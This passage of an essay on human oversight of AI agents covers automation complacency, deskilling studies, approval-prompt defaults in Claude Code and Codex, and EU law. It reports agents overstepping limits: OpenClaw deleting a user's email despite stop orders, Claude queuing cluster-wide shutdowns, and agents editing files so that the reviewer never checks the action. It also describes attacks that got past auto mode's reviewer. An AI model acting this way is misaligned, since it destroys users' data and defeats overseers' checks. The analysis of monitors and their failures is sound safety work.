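Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* uses a simple model to show how a better AI could lead to worse decisions. Suppose a correct hiring decision is worth $1 to a recruiter, and checking an application carefully takes 20 cents' worth of effort but always reveals the right answer. If the AI is right 75% of the time, following it earns 75 cents on average and checking earns 80 cents, so the recruiter checks and makes no mistakes. If the AI is right 85% of the time, following it earns 85 cents on average, so the recruiter stops checking and 15% of the decisions are wrong. Skipping the check makes sense for the recruiter, but the mistakes hurt the employer and the applicants.

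Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, who each read 44 job applications and judged whether the candidates were good enough at mathematics to interview. The applications came from an international survey of adult skills, so the candidates' real test scores were known. Recruiters worked either without AI or with an AI that was right 100%, about 85% or about 75% of the time. They knew how accurate their AI was, practised with feedback on the first 12 applications, and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

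Recruiters with the 85%-accurate AI spent less time on each application than those with the 75%-accurate AI, and followed its recommendations more often. The two groups made a similar share of correct decisions. The group with the less accurate AI did significantly better only on a ten-point score that also counted recruiters' confidence.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, objects that the better AI would have done best without a recruiter. Collins estimates from the paper's regression results that recruiters were right 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the weaker AI and 74.4% with the better one. If recruiters with the better AI had accepted every recommendation, they would have been right about 85% of the time, so for every 100 applications they must have overturned about 11 more correct recommendations than wrong ones. The model assumes that effort leads to the right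 answer, but these recruiters were wrong more than a quarter of the time when they worked alone.

Collins also doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate. It only just reached statistical significance, and the descriptions of the two AIs differed by only a few words and the accuracy figure. Collins is more optimistic about the results on time and effort. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that people put in less effort when AI is better, but weak evidence that this leads to worse decisions. Inattention may harm an email user more than it harmed these recruiters, because she knows things the agent doesn't, such as which unfamiliar sender she has been waiting to hear from.

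### Stopping in time

Even people who are paying attention may react more slowly when they share control. *Sharing control with a machine impairs human response inhibition* (Bissett, Achyutuni and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 40 people with a task modelled on partly automated driving. Participants pressed a key with a controlled amount of force to track something on a screen, much as a driver holds a steady speed, and had to stop when a signal appeared. In some parts of the experiment, an automated system usually stopped for them. When it didn't, they were worse at stopping on their own.

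Bissett described the design on Cecilia Callas's podcast *Remaining Human*. Nearly all participants stopped more slowly, even though the researchers had told them that the system would sometimes fail. Obvious inattention can't explain the result, because participants had no phones to distract them, were watching the screen and were still pressing the key.

However, participants may have waited because the system usually did the job for them and a late stop in a key-pressing task harms nobody. They might wait less if a mistake could injure someone. The experiment also can't show how much later a driver would brake on a real road. Bissett noted that US road deaths rose from about 1.1 to 1.33 per 100 million vehicle miles between 2013 and 2022, as partly automated cars spread, but added that drivers' phone use may be a bigger cause.

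A split-second delay matters when someone is driving, but it rarely matters when an agent is managing an inbox, because the user may take minutes or hours to notice a problem. For agents, the experiment is more relevant as a warning about backup systems. People who know that automated review will usually block a harmful command may be slower to block one themselves, although Bissett and colleagues did not test this.

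### Skill and persistence

After stopping an agent, a user often has to finish the job. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested how well people work just after losing an AI's help. They ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in the US, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. One group could ask GPT-5 for help during the first part of the session, and a control group worked without it. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave both groups the same three problems. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

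These are the average results on the three final problems:

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, after AI | Solved, control | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, control |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group could get those answers from GPT-5. Together with an attention check, this rule removed 26% of the control group but only 3% of the AI group, so more weak participants stayed in the AI group. The second experiment selected people using a short test they took without AI, and the gap in problems solved fell from 17 percentage points to 6. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically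 significant.

The control group may have done better partly because it had just practiced solving similar problems unaided, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that the AI group lost any skill. In the second experiment, the 61% of the AI group who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who said they had mainly asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group. Because participants chose how to use the AI, this comparison can't show that asking for answers caused the difference.

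The sessions lasted about 15 minutes and the test followed immediately, so Liu and colleagues can't say whether the effect would last until the next day or grow with months of use. Participants also lost nothing by skipping. A user whose agent has left her mailbox in a mess has a strong reason to keep trying.

Evidence from hospitals covers longer periods and people with years of training. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish centres where doctors use a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The centres had introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen, but doctors still performed some examinations without it. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in two periods, the three months before it was introduced and the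 three months after.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports results for 19 experienced doctors and 1,443 colonoscopies performed without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these examinations before AI was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to the researchers' comments in The Hospitalist. Doctors and patients were not randomly assigned to the two periods, so, as the review points out, a change in the kinds of patients, the season or a wider trend could also explain the drop.

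A Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before they used the AI and in 27.2% after the researchers removed it. Yuichi Mori worked on both this study and the Polish one.

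That small difference could be due to chance. The experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp were an estimated 7% lower afterwards, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. The Norwegian result is therefore compatible with a modest lasting loss, but hard to reconcile with one as large as in the Polish study, which estimated that the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower.

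The two results may be compatible because the Polish doctors were still using AI on some patients while working without it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline may fade once doctors stop using AI. If so, the Polish doctors may have got used to looking less carefully without losing the ability to look well. Retraining would then not be the obvious remedy. The problem would be worst for people who constantly switch between supervising an AI and doing the same work alone, as many users of agents do.

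### Asking an agent to stop and making it stop

Summer Yue was watching when OpenClaw began deleting her email, but her orders to stop had no effect. HackerNoon's *Your Agent Doesn't Need to Be Malicious to Ruin Your Day* quotes those orders, which ended with "STOP OPENCLAW". Killing the agent's processes on the computer that ran it did stop the deletions.

Yue's typed orders were requests, because an ordinary message to an agent is just more text for its language model. It has no effect until the model reads it and complies, and in the meantime a command that the agent has already started can keep running. With an enforced stop, other software ends the agent's process or cuts off its access to the mailbox, whether or not the model complies. A user can tell a request from an enforced stop by asking whether it would still work if the model ignored it.

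A message can also trigger an enforced stop if a program checks for a particular word before passing the text to the model. OpenClaw may have had such a control. 3DTested's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI alignment director* reports that readers told Yue that a plain "stop" is hard-coded into the software. The orders HackerNoon quotes all contained other words. If the readers were right, a shorter message might have worked from her phone, but a user couldn't tell from an ordinary chat window that the software enforces "stop" but treats "Stop don't do anything" as a request to the model. Sterz and colleagues' condition of epistemic access includes knowing which interventions exist, and Yue apparently didn't know about this one.

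Some readers suggested having a second OpenClaw agent monitor the first. This would help only if the second agent could shut down the first by technical means. If it could only send messages, it would be making requests too, and it might lose its own instructions when its working history grew too long.

Yan concludes from the incident that even an enforced stop can come too late, because a person may not be able to react before an agent has done the damage. Bainbridge had reached a stricter conclusion about plants that can fail within seconds. They need a reliable automatic response, and nobody should build a plant without one if the consequences of failure are unacceptable. The equivalent for an email agent would be a technical limit on how many messages it can delete without the user's confirmation, which would work even if she wasn't watching. Stopping the agent doesn't restore what it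 has already deleted, so users also need a way to undo its actions.

### When delegation costs little

Some users have no skill to lose. Someone who has never programmed can't forget how by asking an agent to write a small script, and without the agent she might have had no script at all. Beginners may also gain from an AI's help. In Norway, doctors who had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial found polyps in 31.9% of examinations before they used the AI and in 39.5% while they used it. Afterwards the rate was 36.3%, not significantly different from the starting rate, so there was no clear sign that their skills had lastingly improved or declined.

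Losing a skill may also be acceptable if nobody will need it. Bissett told Callas that it wouldn't be terrible if people stopped learning to drive once cars could fully drive themselves. The danger comes from systems that still rely on a person to take over. By the same reasoning, a user can safely forget how to sort newsletters if mistakes would do her no harm, but not how to check a tax return she is still responsible for.

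A complete beginner has no skill to lose by delegating, but her oversight is limited from the start. She can stop a script that obviously goes wrong, but she may not be able to tell if it copies the wrong files. Technical limits or help from someone more knowledgeable would protect her better than encouragement to watch closely.

Delegation can also free attention for more important decisions. Bainbridge describes a study in which pilots in an aircraft emergency planned more deeply when an autopilot was on, perhaps because they no longer had to control the plane from moment to moment. But in abnormal weather and other difficult conditions outside the aircraft, they planned less deeply with the autopilot on, presumably because it was handling those conditions for them. In another experiment, people controlled a single simple process better by hand but performed better with an autopilot in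 a complex cockpit simulator. Automation seems to help most when people would otherwise have too much to do.

People don't always hand over control when they most need the help. Bainbridge cites an observation that operators let a computer make most decisions about assigning work when they had little to do, but overruled it much more often when they were busy. She stresses that people need to know which tasks the computer is handling and how. An agent that clears out newsletters can give its user more time for a difficult message from a client, but only if she knows that it has left that message for her to answer.

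## Does demand for convenience weaken oversight?

An email user saves time whenever her agent acts without asking. If it then sends a confidential file to the wrong client, her employer and the people named in the file share the loss. This gap between who benefits and who pays is the basis of an argument that convenience weakens oversight even if nobody wants it to:

1. Interruptions cost the user time immediately.
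2. The harms they prevent are rare, and fall partly on other people.
3. Companies that sell agents compete on how easy their products are to use.
4. Default settings therefore move towards fewer checks.

Some invented figures show how this could happen. Suppose a user answers 10,000 approval prompts at five seconds each. That takes about 14 hours, or about $830 of her time at $60 an hour. One of the 10,000 actions would cause $2,000 of damage, of which she would bear $500. If she is sure to catch it, the prompts save more than they cost, but she is still better off without them because other people would bear most of the damage. If she has only a one in seven chance of catching it, the prompts prevent about $290 of damage on average, which is less than they cost even counting everyone's losses.

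The first step has the best evidence. Programmers approve nearly every prompt they see, and many have written rules to reduce the number of prompts. Some have also automated their approvals. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), Anthropic's account of three business customers, describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who built a tool to answer prompts before Anthropic offered one. The engineer's tool approved about 90% of actions and sent the sensitive ones to a person.

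There is also some evidence that harms are rare. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 actions taken within OpenAI by its coding agent, Codex. Only 720 would have needed a person's approval, and an automated reviewer refused seven of those. A refused action isn't necessarily harmful, and the reviewer may have approved harmful ones.

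Evidence about who bears the losses is mostly anecdotal. In one incident Anthropic describes, Claude tried to stop processes across roughly 2,000 units of a computing cluster and queued deletions that would have shut down hundreds of processors that were training AI models. Automated review blocked the commands. The damage could easily have reached people who had no part in the original instruction. But a few such cases aren't enough to estimate what share of losses falls on people other than the user who gave the instruction.

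The third step is plausible but harder to establish. Companies advertise fewer interruptions, but they also advertise safety, and none of this evidence shows that a company lost customers because its agent asked too many questions. The fourth step is easier to test because companies publish their default settings.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic introduced auto mode, its form of automated review for Claude Code, as an optional preview in March 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* described it as a "middle path" between skipping all checks and approving every file change and command. In an engineering post, Anthropic wrote that it designed auto mode for people who were already skipping the checks and for tasks where careful approval wasn't worth the effort.

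A general release followed in July. From 14 August, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had chosen another setting. In October Anthropic announced that it would extend the default to most Claude apps on those plans. By late November, according to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode was the default for interactive Claude Code sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor on every plan, except for organisations that use a special configuration for US health-privacy rules. The setting had been meant mainly for people who skipped checks, and within eight months it was the default for almost everyone.

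Anthropic gives two main reasons for the change. The first is that automated review protects people better than prompts do. The company cites the experiment in which paid testers missed most planted commands, as well as real sessions from May and June that its safety system had flagged and another model graded for harm. Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

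However, users chose which mode to use. One of Vorwerck's interviewees, an engineer at the payroll company Gusto, turns off auto mode when he works on production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. If other people do the same, manual sessions will contain more serious harm even if the two checks work equally well. The sample also included only flagged sessions, so the percentages aren't rates of harm in ordinary use.

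The second reason is productivity. Anthropic says that people who use auto mode on its Team and Enterprise plans submit about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed sets of code changes. This wasn't a randomised comparison, and programmers who already delegated a lot may have been the first to adopt auto mode. More pull requests also don't necessarily mean more useful software.

If the 25% increase is real, reviewers have more work. A team that submits 25% more pull requests but spends the same number of hours on review has 20% less time for each. The later review may also become automated. In *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), GitHub announced that its AI reviewer could approve pull requests if an administrator turns this on.

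### What other agents do by default

OpenAI made a different choice for Codex. Its *权限*, the Chinese edition of its guide to permissions, recommends starting with "Ask for approval" for most tasks. In the desktop app, people have to enable automated review in the settings before they can select it. They also have to do this for full access, which removes approval altogether.

Codex still asks for approval less often than this suggests. It works inside a sandbox, which limits the files and network connections it can use, and most actions inside the sandbox need no approval. In the breakdown by Trębacz and colleagues, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside. By default, Codex asks for approval when it needs to go outside the sandbox. With automated review switched on, another AI agent answers those requests, and Codex stops for a person about 200 times less often. OpenAI calls this "a reviewer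 swap, not a permission grant" because the sandbox's limits stay the same.

Some changes have strengthened oversight. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Permission Hardening*, reports that OpenAI removed a shortcut called "full-auto" in August. On Linux, Codex also began to refuse access to a file when its rules were ambiguous. ChatGPT may still show users an approval card before it acts in a connected app, such as a mailbox.

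Competition therefore hasn't forced every company to adopt the same default. But it may be too early to see its full effect, because Anthropic changed its default only in August.

### Windows prompts and driver monitoring

Software companies have faced this problem before. Windows Vista, released to consumers in 2007, asked for permission whenever a program needed administrator privileges, and many people hated these prompts. In 2008 Ben Fathi, a Microsoft vice president, reported that people approved 89% of them in Vista and 91% after its first major update. In a laboratory study, only 13% of participants could explain in detail why they had seen one.

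Microsoft reduced the number of prompts in two ways. First, Vista's warnings pushed software makers to write programs that didn't need administrator powers, and the number of programs and tasks that triggered a prompt fell from about 775,000 to about 168,000 in a year. Those prompts were no longer needed because the programs could do less damage. Then, in Windows 7, Microsoft stopped asking by default when people changed Windows' own settings. It did this by letting some of its own programs gain administrator powers silently, and independent developers soon showed that malicious software could exploit those programs. People who knew about Vista's stricter setting could still choose it.

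The Windows case supports the claim that irritation leads companies to loosen their defaults. It also shows that prompts can fall because programs have become safer or because checks have become weaker. Rewritten programs had less power to misuse, while the new default gave some programs the same power with fewer prompts.

Driver monitoring fits the argument about harm to others more closely, because an inattentive driver can kill someone in another car. Partly automated cars steer and brake by themselves but require the driver to keep watching the road. Tesla's Autopilot originally checked this mainly by detecting force on the steering wheel, which shows that someone is holding the wheel but not where they are looking.

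In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the US to add stronger warnings, after the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) found that Autopilot's controls might not prevent misuse. NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024, having identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse seemed to have played a part. It also opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked, noting that part of the remedy required owners to opt in and that drivers could easily reverse it.

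Tesla later loosened one of the checks. In 2024 it dropped the regular reminder to touch the wheel in its more advanced system, as long as a cabin camera detected that the driver was watching the road. A camera may be a better check, because it measures attention more directly. But in December 2025 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said that a new version would let drivers text in some traffic conditions, although most US states ban texting while driving. The camera doesn't improve oversight if Tesla also lets drivers look away for longer.

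Market pressure doesn't seem to have produced strong driver monitoring elsewhere in the car industry. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, rated the safeguards in 14 partly automated driving systems and gave 11 of them its lowest grade. Tesla tightened its warnings after a regulator intervened. No regulator has comparable experience ordering changes to the approval settings of email or coding agents.

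### Why removing prompts may help

Defenders of automated review reply that the prompts protected people very little. If a person approves almost everything, removing the prompt lets through only the few dangerous actions she would have stopped. Keeping it may even make her less safe, because she may get irritated and switch off every check.

Trębacz and colleagues describe demand for convenience weakening oversight inside OpenAI. Some people switched Codex to full access. A sizeable minority of users had written rules that allowed every command beginning with "python". One person's settings always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with checks turned off. These users worked at a leading AI company, so ignorance of the risks is unlikely to explain all of these choices.

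The right comparison is therefore between automated review and what people would do without it. For the quarter of Claude Code sessions that started with permission checks bypassed, even an imperfect reviewer is an improvement. An automated reviewer also doesn't tire, so it could do better than a person who means to read every prompt but stops after the first twenty.

This is a strong reply to anyone who measures safety by the number of prompts, but it doesn't justify every reduction in prompts. Someone who reads prompts carefully may be worse off with automated review, as Anthropic acknowledged in March. There are also other ways to replace poor prompts. In Codex's sandbox, for example, an agent can work without asking because it cannot reach most of what it could otherwise damage.

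### Removed, moved or improved?

A company that shows users fewer approval prompts may remove a check, so that nothing examines an action before it happens, or move the check to another person, an AI model or a different time. Moving a check can make oversight better or worse, depending on who was checking before. Oversight improves if more harmful actions are stopped or reversed.

| Change | What happens to the check |
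|---|---|
| Claude Code edits files inside a project in auto mode | Removed before the edit; the user can still review it later |
| Claude Code runs a command that a careful user would have read | Moved to an AI model, possibly for the worse |
| Claude Code runs a command that a hurried user would have approved | Moved to an AI model, probably for the better |
| A user who skipped all checks switches to auto mode | Improved |
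| A Codex user turns on automated review | Moved to an AI model; the sandbox stays |
| Software makers rewrite programs for Vista | Improved, because the programs have less power |
| Windows 7 stops asking about Windows settings | Removed by default |
| Tesla adds warnings in the 2023 recall | Intended to improve; NHTSA questioned whether it did |
| Tesla replaces wheel reminders with a camera | Moved to another sensor, with an uncertain effect |

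Claude Code used to ask before every change to a file, but in auto mode it can edit most files inside the user's project without prior review. Anthropic's reason is that programmers can inspect and reverse these edits using version control, software that records each change. That works if programmers do inspect the edits. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that agents sometimes edited a file to achieve what they would normally do with a command, so auto mode's reviewing model never checked the action. In the paper's test, such edits made up 36.8% of the actions that changed something.

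Auto mode also encourages Claude to keep going without asking clarifying questions. These questions let the user correct a misunderstanding before it leads to overreach, even though they aren't approval prompts. An agent that asks which old messages to delete may prevent a mistake that a reviewer would otherwise have to recognise later.

For some users, auto mode adds checks. It suspends standing rules that allow any Python program to run, so commands that used to run automatically now go to the reviewing model. Anthropic has also instructed that model never to allow certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service. To take one of those actions, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

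When Anthropic made auto mode the default, it automatically switched people who had never chosen a setting and therefore saw prompts. People who had chosen to bypass all checks by default kept that setting, although Anthropic might ask them once whether they wanted to switch. The change therefore reached careful reviewers, for whom auto mode could be worse, more directly than some of the people it was most likely to help. It probably still helped many people who had been approving prompts without reading them.

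### Did consumers ask for this?

In surveys, many people want to keep the final say, which casts doubt on the argument's assumption that companies are responding to what consumers want. Even enthusiastic users of auto mode make exceptions. A manager at Garner Health, another of Vorwerck's customers, uses it in every session but has set it not to approve messages to other people. The engineer at Nuro uses it for all his coding but returns to manual approval when Claude reviews a colleague's code for him.

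Some people want more approval prompts than they get. In *How to get Codex to ask for approval before making any changes*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, a user looks for a way to make the agent ask before it edits code. One request doesn't show how common this wish is. Anthropic's marketing appeals to both the wish for convenience and the wish for control. *Claude Cowork and chat are now one Claude* invites people to "hand over the task" and promises that they will "keep the final say".

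People's behavior before August is better evidence of demand than their behavior since. When Claude Code asked for approval by default, people had to do something to avoid the requests, and many did. That shows they wanted fewer interruptions, though not that they wanted any particular replacement. Now that auto mode is the default, its users also include people who have never thought about the setting, as Vonk (2026) points out in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*. People can use a default heavily while preferring something else. Similarly, players in Zhu and colleagues' bargaining experiment often used a form of delegation that few of them would have chosen.

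The person who uses an agent isn't always the one who buys it. Garner Health set auto mode as the default for all 550 employees. An employer may value the extra output more than an employee values keeping control, and the employee may get the blame when something goes wrong.

Anthropic also has an interest in auto mode, because it sells AI work and benefits when customers can leave more of it running. It says auto mode makes models built for long tasks more practical, and Vorwerck reports that Claude Code now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. Consumer demand is therefore only part of the cause. People wanted fewer interruptions, but employers and sellers also gained from the change, and Anthropic chose how to make it.

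### When the seller runs the check

Anthropic builds both the agent and the model that reviews it, decides which tests are good enough, and runs the review. The agent and reviewer are usually both Claude models, so they might miss some of the same problems. Anthropic also has a financial interest in the result, while a user who approves actions badly does not.

Anthropic brought in Apollo Research, an outside company that tests AI safety, to attack auto mode's reviewer and help strengthen it. Apollo then tested the reviewer on attacks Anthropic had never seen. This guards against the risk that Anthropic had fixed only the examples it knew about. The strengthened reviewer caught about half of the new attacks it would previously have missed, and missed about 2% of those it would previously have caught.

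A second commissioned test provides less evidence about the automated reviewer, because the models resisted nearly all of the attacks without it. Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, but even with permission checks bypassed, only 0.09% succeeded.

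Willison, the software developer who described Yue's screenshots, agreed in August that automated review was better than constant approval prompts. But Willison wanted more independent confirmation of the prompt injection results, and preferred to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm. Less than three weeks later, Willison reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026) that independent security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack that got past auto mode in most attempts.

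Ji and colleagues had already tested an earlier version on deliberately ambiguous tasks and found a far higher miss rate than Anthropic reported. They attribute the gap to the different tasks and don't think the results contradict each other. But the miss rate depends heavily on which tasks are used, and in an internal test the seller chooses them.

Outsiders can test Codex's automated reviewer more easily than Anthropic's auto mode because OpenAI has published the reviewer's code. Anthropic has not released the source code for auto mode, so *Ajar* (2026), a comparison of ways to restrict agents, had to test it inside Claude Code. Published code doesn't show how well a reviewer performs on real work, though, and Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that testers misled the Codex reviewer into approving commands.

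A seller has advantages as a reviewer. It sees attacks on many customers and can fix a weakness for all of them at once, while a software update can't make a tired person more attentive. But it also faces the same incentive that weakened the prompts. Customers notice immediately when a reviewer blocks harmless work, and they may complain or leave. They may never learn that it allowed something dangerous, especially if someone else is harmed. A seller that made its reviewer slightly more lenient would therefore please its customers long before anyone could measure the harm.

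## What does the law require, and can users waive it?

A legal duty can protect people whom an agent's seller and user have little reason to protect. Two European Union laws deal directly with human oversight of automated systems. The AI Act requires oversight of systems intended for certain high-risk uses. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people rights over important decisions that computers make about them. Neither law gives the user of an ordinary email agent a right to approve its actions.

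### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The amended text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, lists what overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
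- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure

The last item requires a system to halt when the user tells it to stop, not just to accept the command. Summer Yue could send orders from her phone, but OpenClaw kept deleting her email. A high-risk system that behaved this way would be hard to reconcile with Article 14.

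The item on automation bias is weaker, because people can know about the tendency and still have it. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites research in which the bias persisted even after people were trained and explicitly told to verify the system.

Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action in advance. But for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions to this rule for policing and border control.

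Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the organisation that uses a high-risk system, which the Act calls the deployer, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, describe the division of responsibility for automation bias between providers and deployers as asymmetric. A provider can build a good stop button, but the deployer decides who watches the system and how much other work that person has. Neither article limits how many decisions one person may have to review in an hour.

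None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the National Law Review reports that an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. They are now due to apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. For AI in products that already have to meet EU safety rules, such as medical devices, they are due to apply from 2 August 2028.

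The delay was partly because the technical standards weren't ready. Providers that follow an official standard are legally presumed to comply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and have so far published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, so providers still have no official standard for what "effective" oversight involves.

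### Does the Act cover a shopping or email agent?

The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the Act's existing definitions cover agents, though agents aren't a separate legal category. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that whether an agent is high-risk depends on what people use it for, not on how it works, so acting by itself isn't enough to make it high-risk. Sorting private email and buying groceries aren't listed as high-risk uses, so Article 14 doesn't apply to an agent sold only for those purposes, even if it can spend a lot of its user's money.

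Many agents have no such narrow purpose. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. An exclusion in the terms of service isn't enough if the marketing promotes such a use. For example, a company that advertises an agent for screening job applicants couldn't avoid the high-risk classification by forbidding hiring decisions in its terms.

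The law firm Hogan Lovells calls this a very significant expansion that could bring chatbots and agents under the high-risk rules. Another firm, William Fry, thinks the Commission has resisted pressure to read the category broadly, and notes that most smart-home appliances sold for convenience fall outside it. Both can be right, because a general agent lacks the narrow purpose of an appliance such as a thermostat. The guidelines are a non-binding draft, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) says it is unsettled whether authorities may look beyond a provider's stated purpose to how people actually use an agent.

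Even if a general agent is high-risk, someone who uses it for personal, non-professional activity has no legal duty to oversee it, because the Act's definition of a deployer, as set out by Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, excludes such use. The provider would still have to design the agent for effective oversight. But Article 14's detailed list describes how a provider must supply a system "to the deployer", so it is unclear how much of the list a private user could rely on.

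If a company uses the same agent to rank job applicants, that counts as a high-risk use, and the company will have to assign competent people to oversee it. If the provider had ruled out use in hiring, the company might also take on the provider's duties, because it would have changed the agent's intended purpose.

Nothing in Article 14 lets users release a provider from its duties by clicking "I agree". But the article imposes no duties for an agent that only handles private email or shopping.

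### What consent changes under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may fully automate such a decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, the law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents.

Even when an organisation relies on consent or a contract to automate a decision, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A loan applicant can therefore agree to let a computer decide, but the bank must have a person available if she objects to the result.

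These rights belong to the person the decision is about, who often isn't the person using the agent. An employer may be happy to let an agent reject job applicants, but it can't consent on their behalf. These examples show how the two articles apply, assuming that the email and shopping agents are sold only for those purposes:

| What the system does | AI Act, Article 14 | GDPR, Article 22 |
|---|---|---|
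| Deletes its user's newsletters | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply, because the effect is too small |
| Buys its user's groceries | Doesn't apply | Probably doesn't apply, for the same reason |
| Refuses a customer's loan | Applies from December 2027 | Applies if no person is meaningfully involved |
| Rejects a job applicant | Applies from December 2027 | Applies if no person is meaningfully involved |
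| Emails a confidential file to the wrong client | Doesn't apply | Probably doesn't apply, because it isn't a decision about a person |

Other privacy rules may cover the leaked file, but neither article would have required anyone to check the email before it went out.

### What counts as meaningful intervention?

Article 22 covers only "solely" automated decisions, so an organisation has an incentive to add a person who approves everything. European regulators have tried to close this loophole. Green cites 2018 guidance from the EU's data protection authorities that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and 2020 guidance from the UK's regulator that rubber-stamping a decision doesn't take it outside Article 22. Green identifies three requirements in these and similar documents. Reviewers must have the competence and authority to disagree, understand how the system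 works, and consider all the relevant information rather than depend on the system's recommendation.

Some of this guidance also treats very frequent agreement with the system as a sign that the decision is really automated. The agreement rate alone is a poor test, because a high rate doesn't prove inattention, and a careless reviewer could look independent by overruling the system at random.

The AI Act treats token reviewers differently. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement doesn't change whether a system is high-risk, so an employer can't avoid the high-risk rules by having a manager sign off on an agent's ranking of applicants. Those guidelines cover only classification, and the Commission hasn't yet issued guidelines on how to meet the requirements.

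*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) proposes more specific tests for what it calls "fictional human oversight", where the reviewer can't exercise independent judgement in practice. It recommends checking whether reviewers have enough expertise, time, evidence and authority, and whether their organisation protects them when they disagree.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out two other conditions. The system must respond to human reasons, and its behaviour must be traceable to someone who understood and could influence it. Its example of failure is a shop in India that distributed food rations using Aadhaar, the national biometric identity system. The system didn't respond to the country's constitutional commitment to food, and no identifiable person was effectively responsible when someone was refused.

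These proposals require more than checking whether a person clicked "approve", but they are hard to turn into a legal test. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) warns that compliance criteria for oversight are difficult to put into practice and that standard evaluation methods may not be enough.

### Delegation as an exercise of control

The law mostly leaves private users free to delegate as they like, and there is a good argument for this. Someone who tells an agent to clear out newsletters has decided that they don't deserve her attention. If the law made her approve each deletion, it would overrule that decision to protect her from a loss she was willing to risk. On this view, choosing to delegate is one way to exercise control, and forced interruptions are paternalistic.

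*Worse Than Human?*, by Bambauer and Risch, provides some evidence that people make such choices for practical reasons. They asked roughly 4,000 people in the US to imagine a decision about a gift card, a bank loan, a place in a clinical trial or a traffic fine. They randomly assigned each person a human or an algorithm as the decision-maker, gave some information about both, and offered the chance to switch.

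Overall, 52.2% of participants chose the algorithm. When it offered a lower cost or a larger benefit, 61% chose it, compared with 43% when it offered neither. People were more cautious about the traffic fine, for which 56% chose a human. In Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers?*, Bambauer and Risch argue that democratic states assume people are the best judges of their own interests. They doubt that society should override someone's choice to accept a less accurate decision for a lower price, especially in everyday matters.

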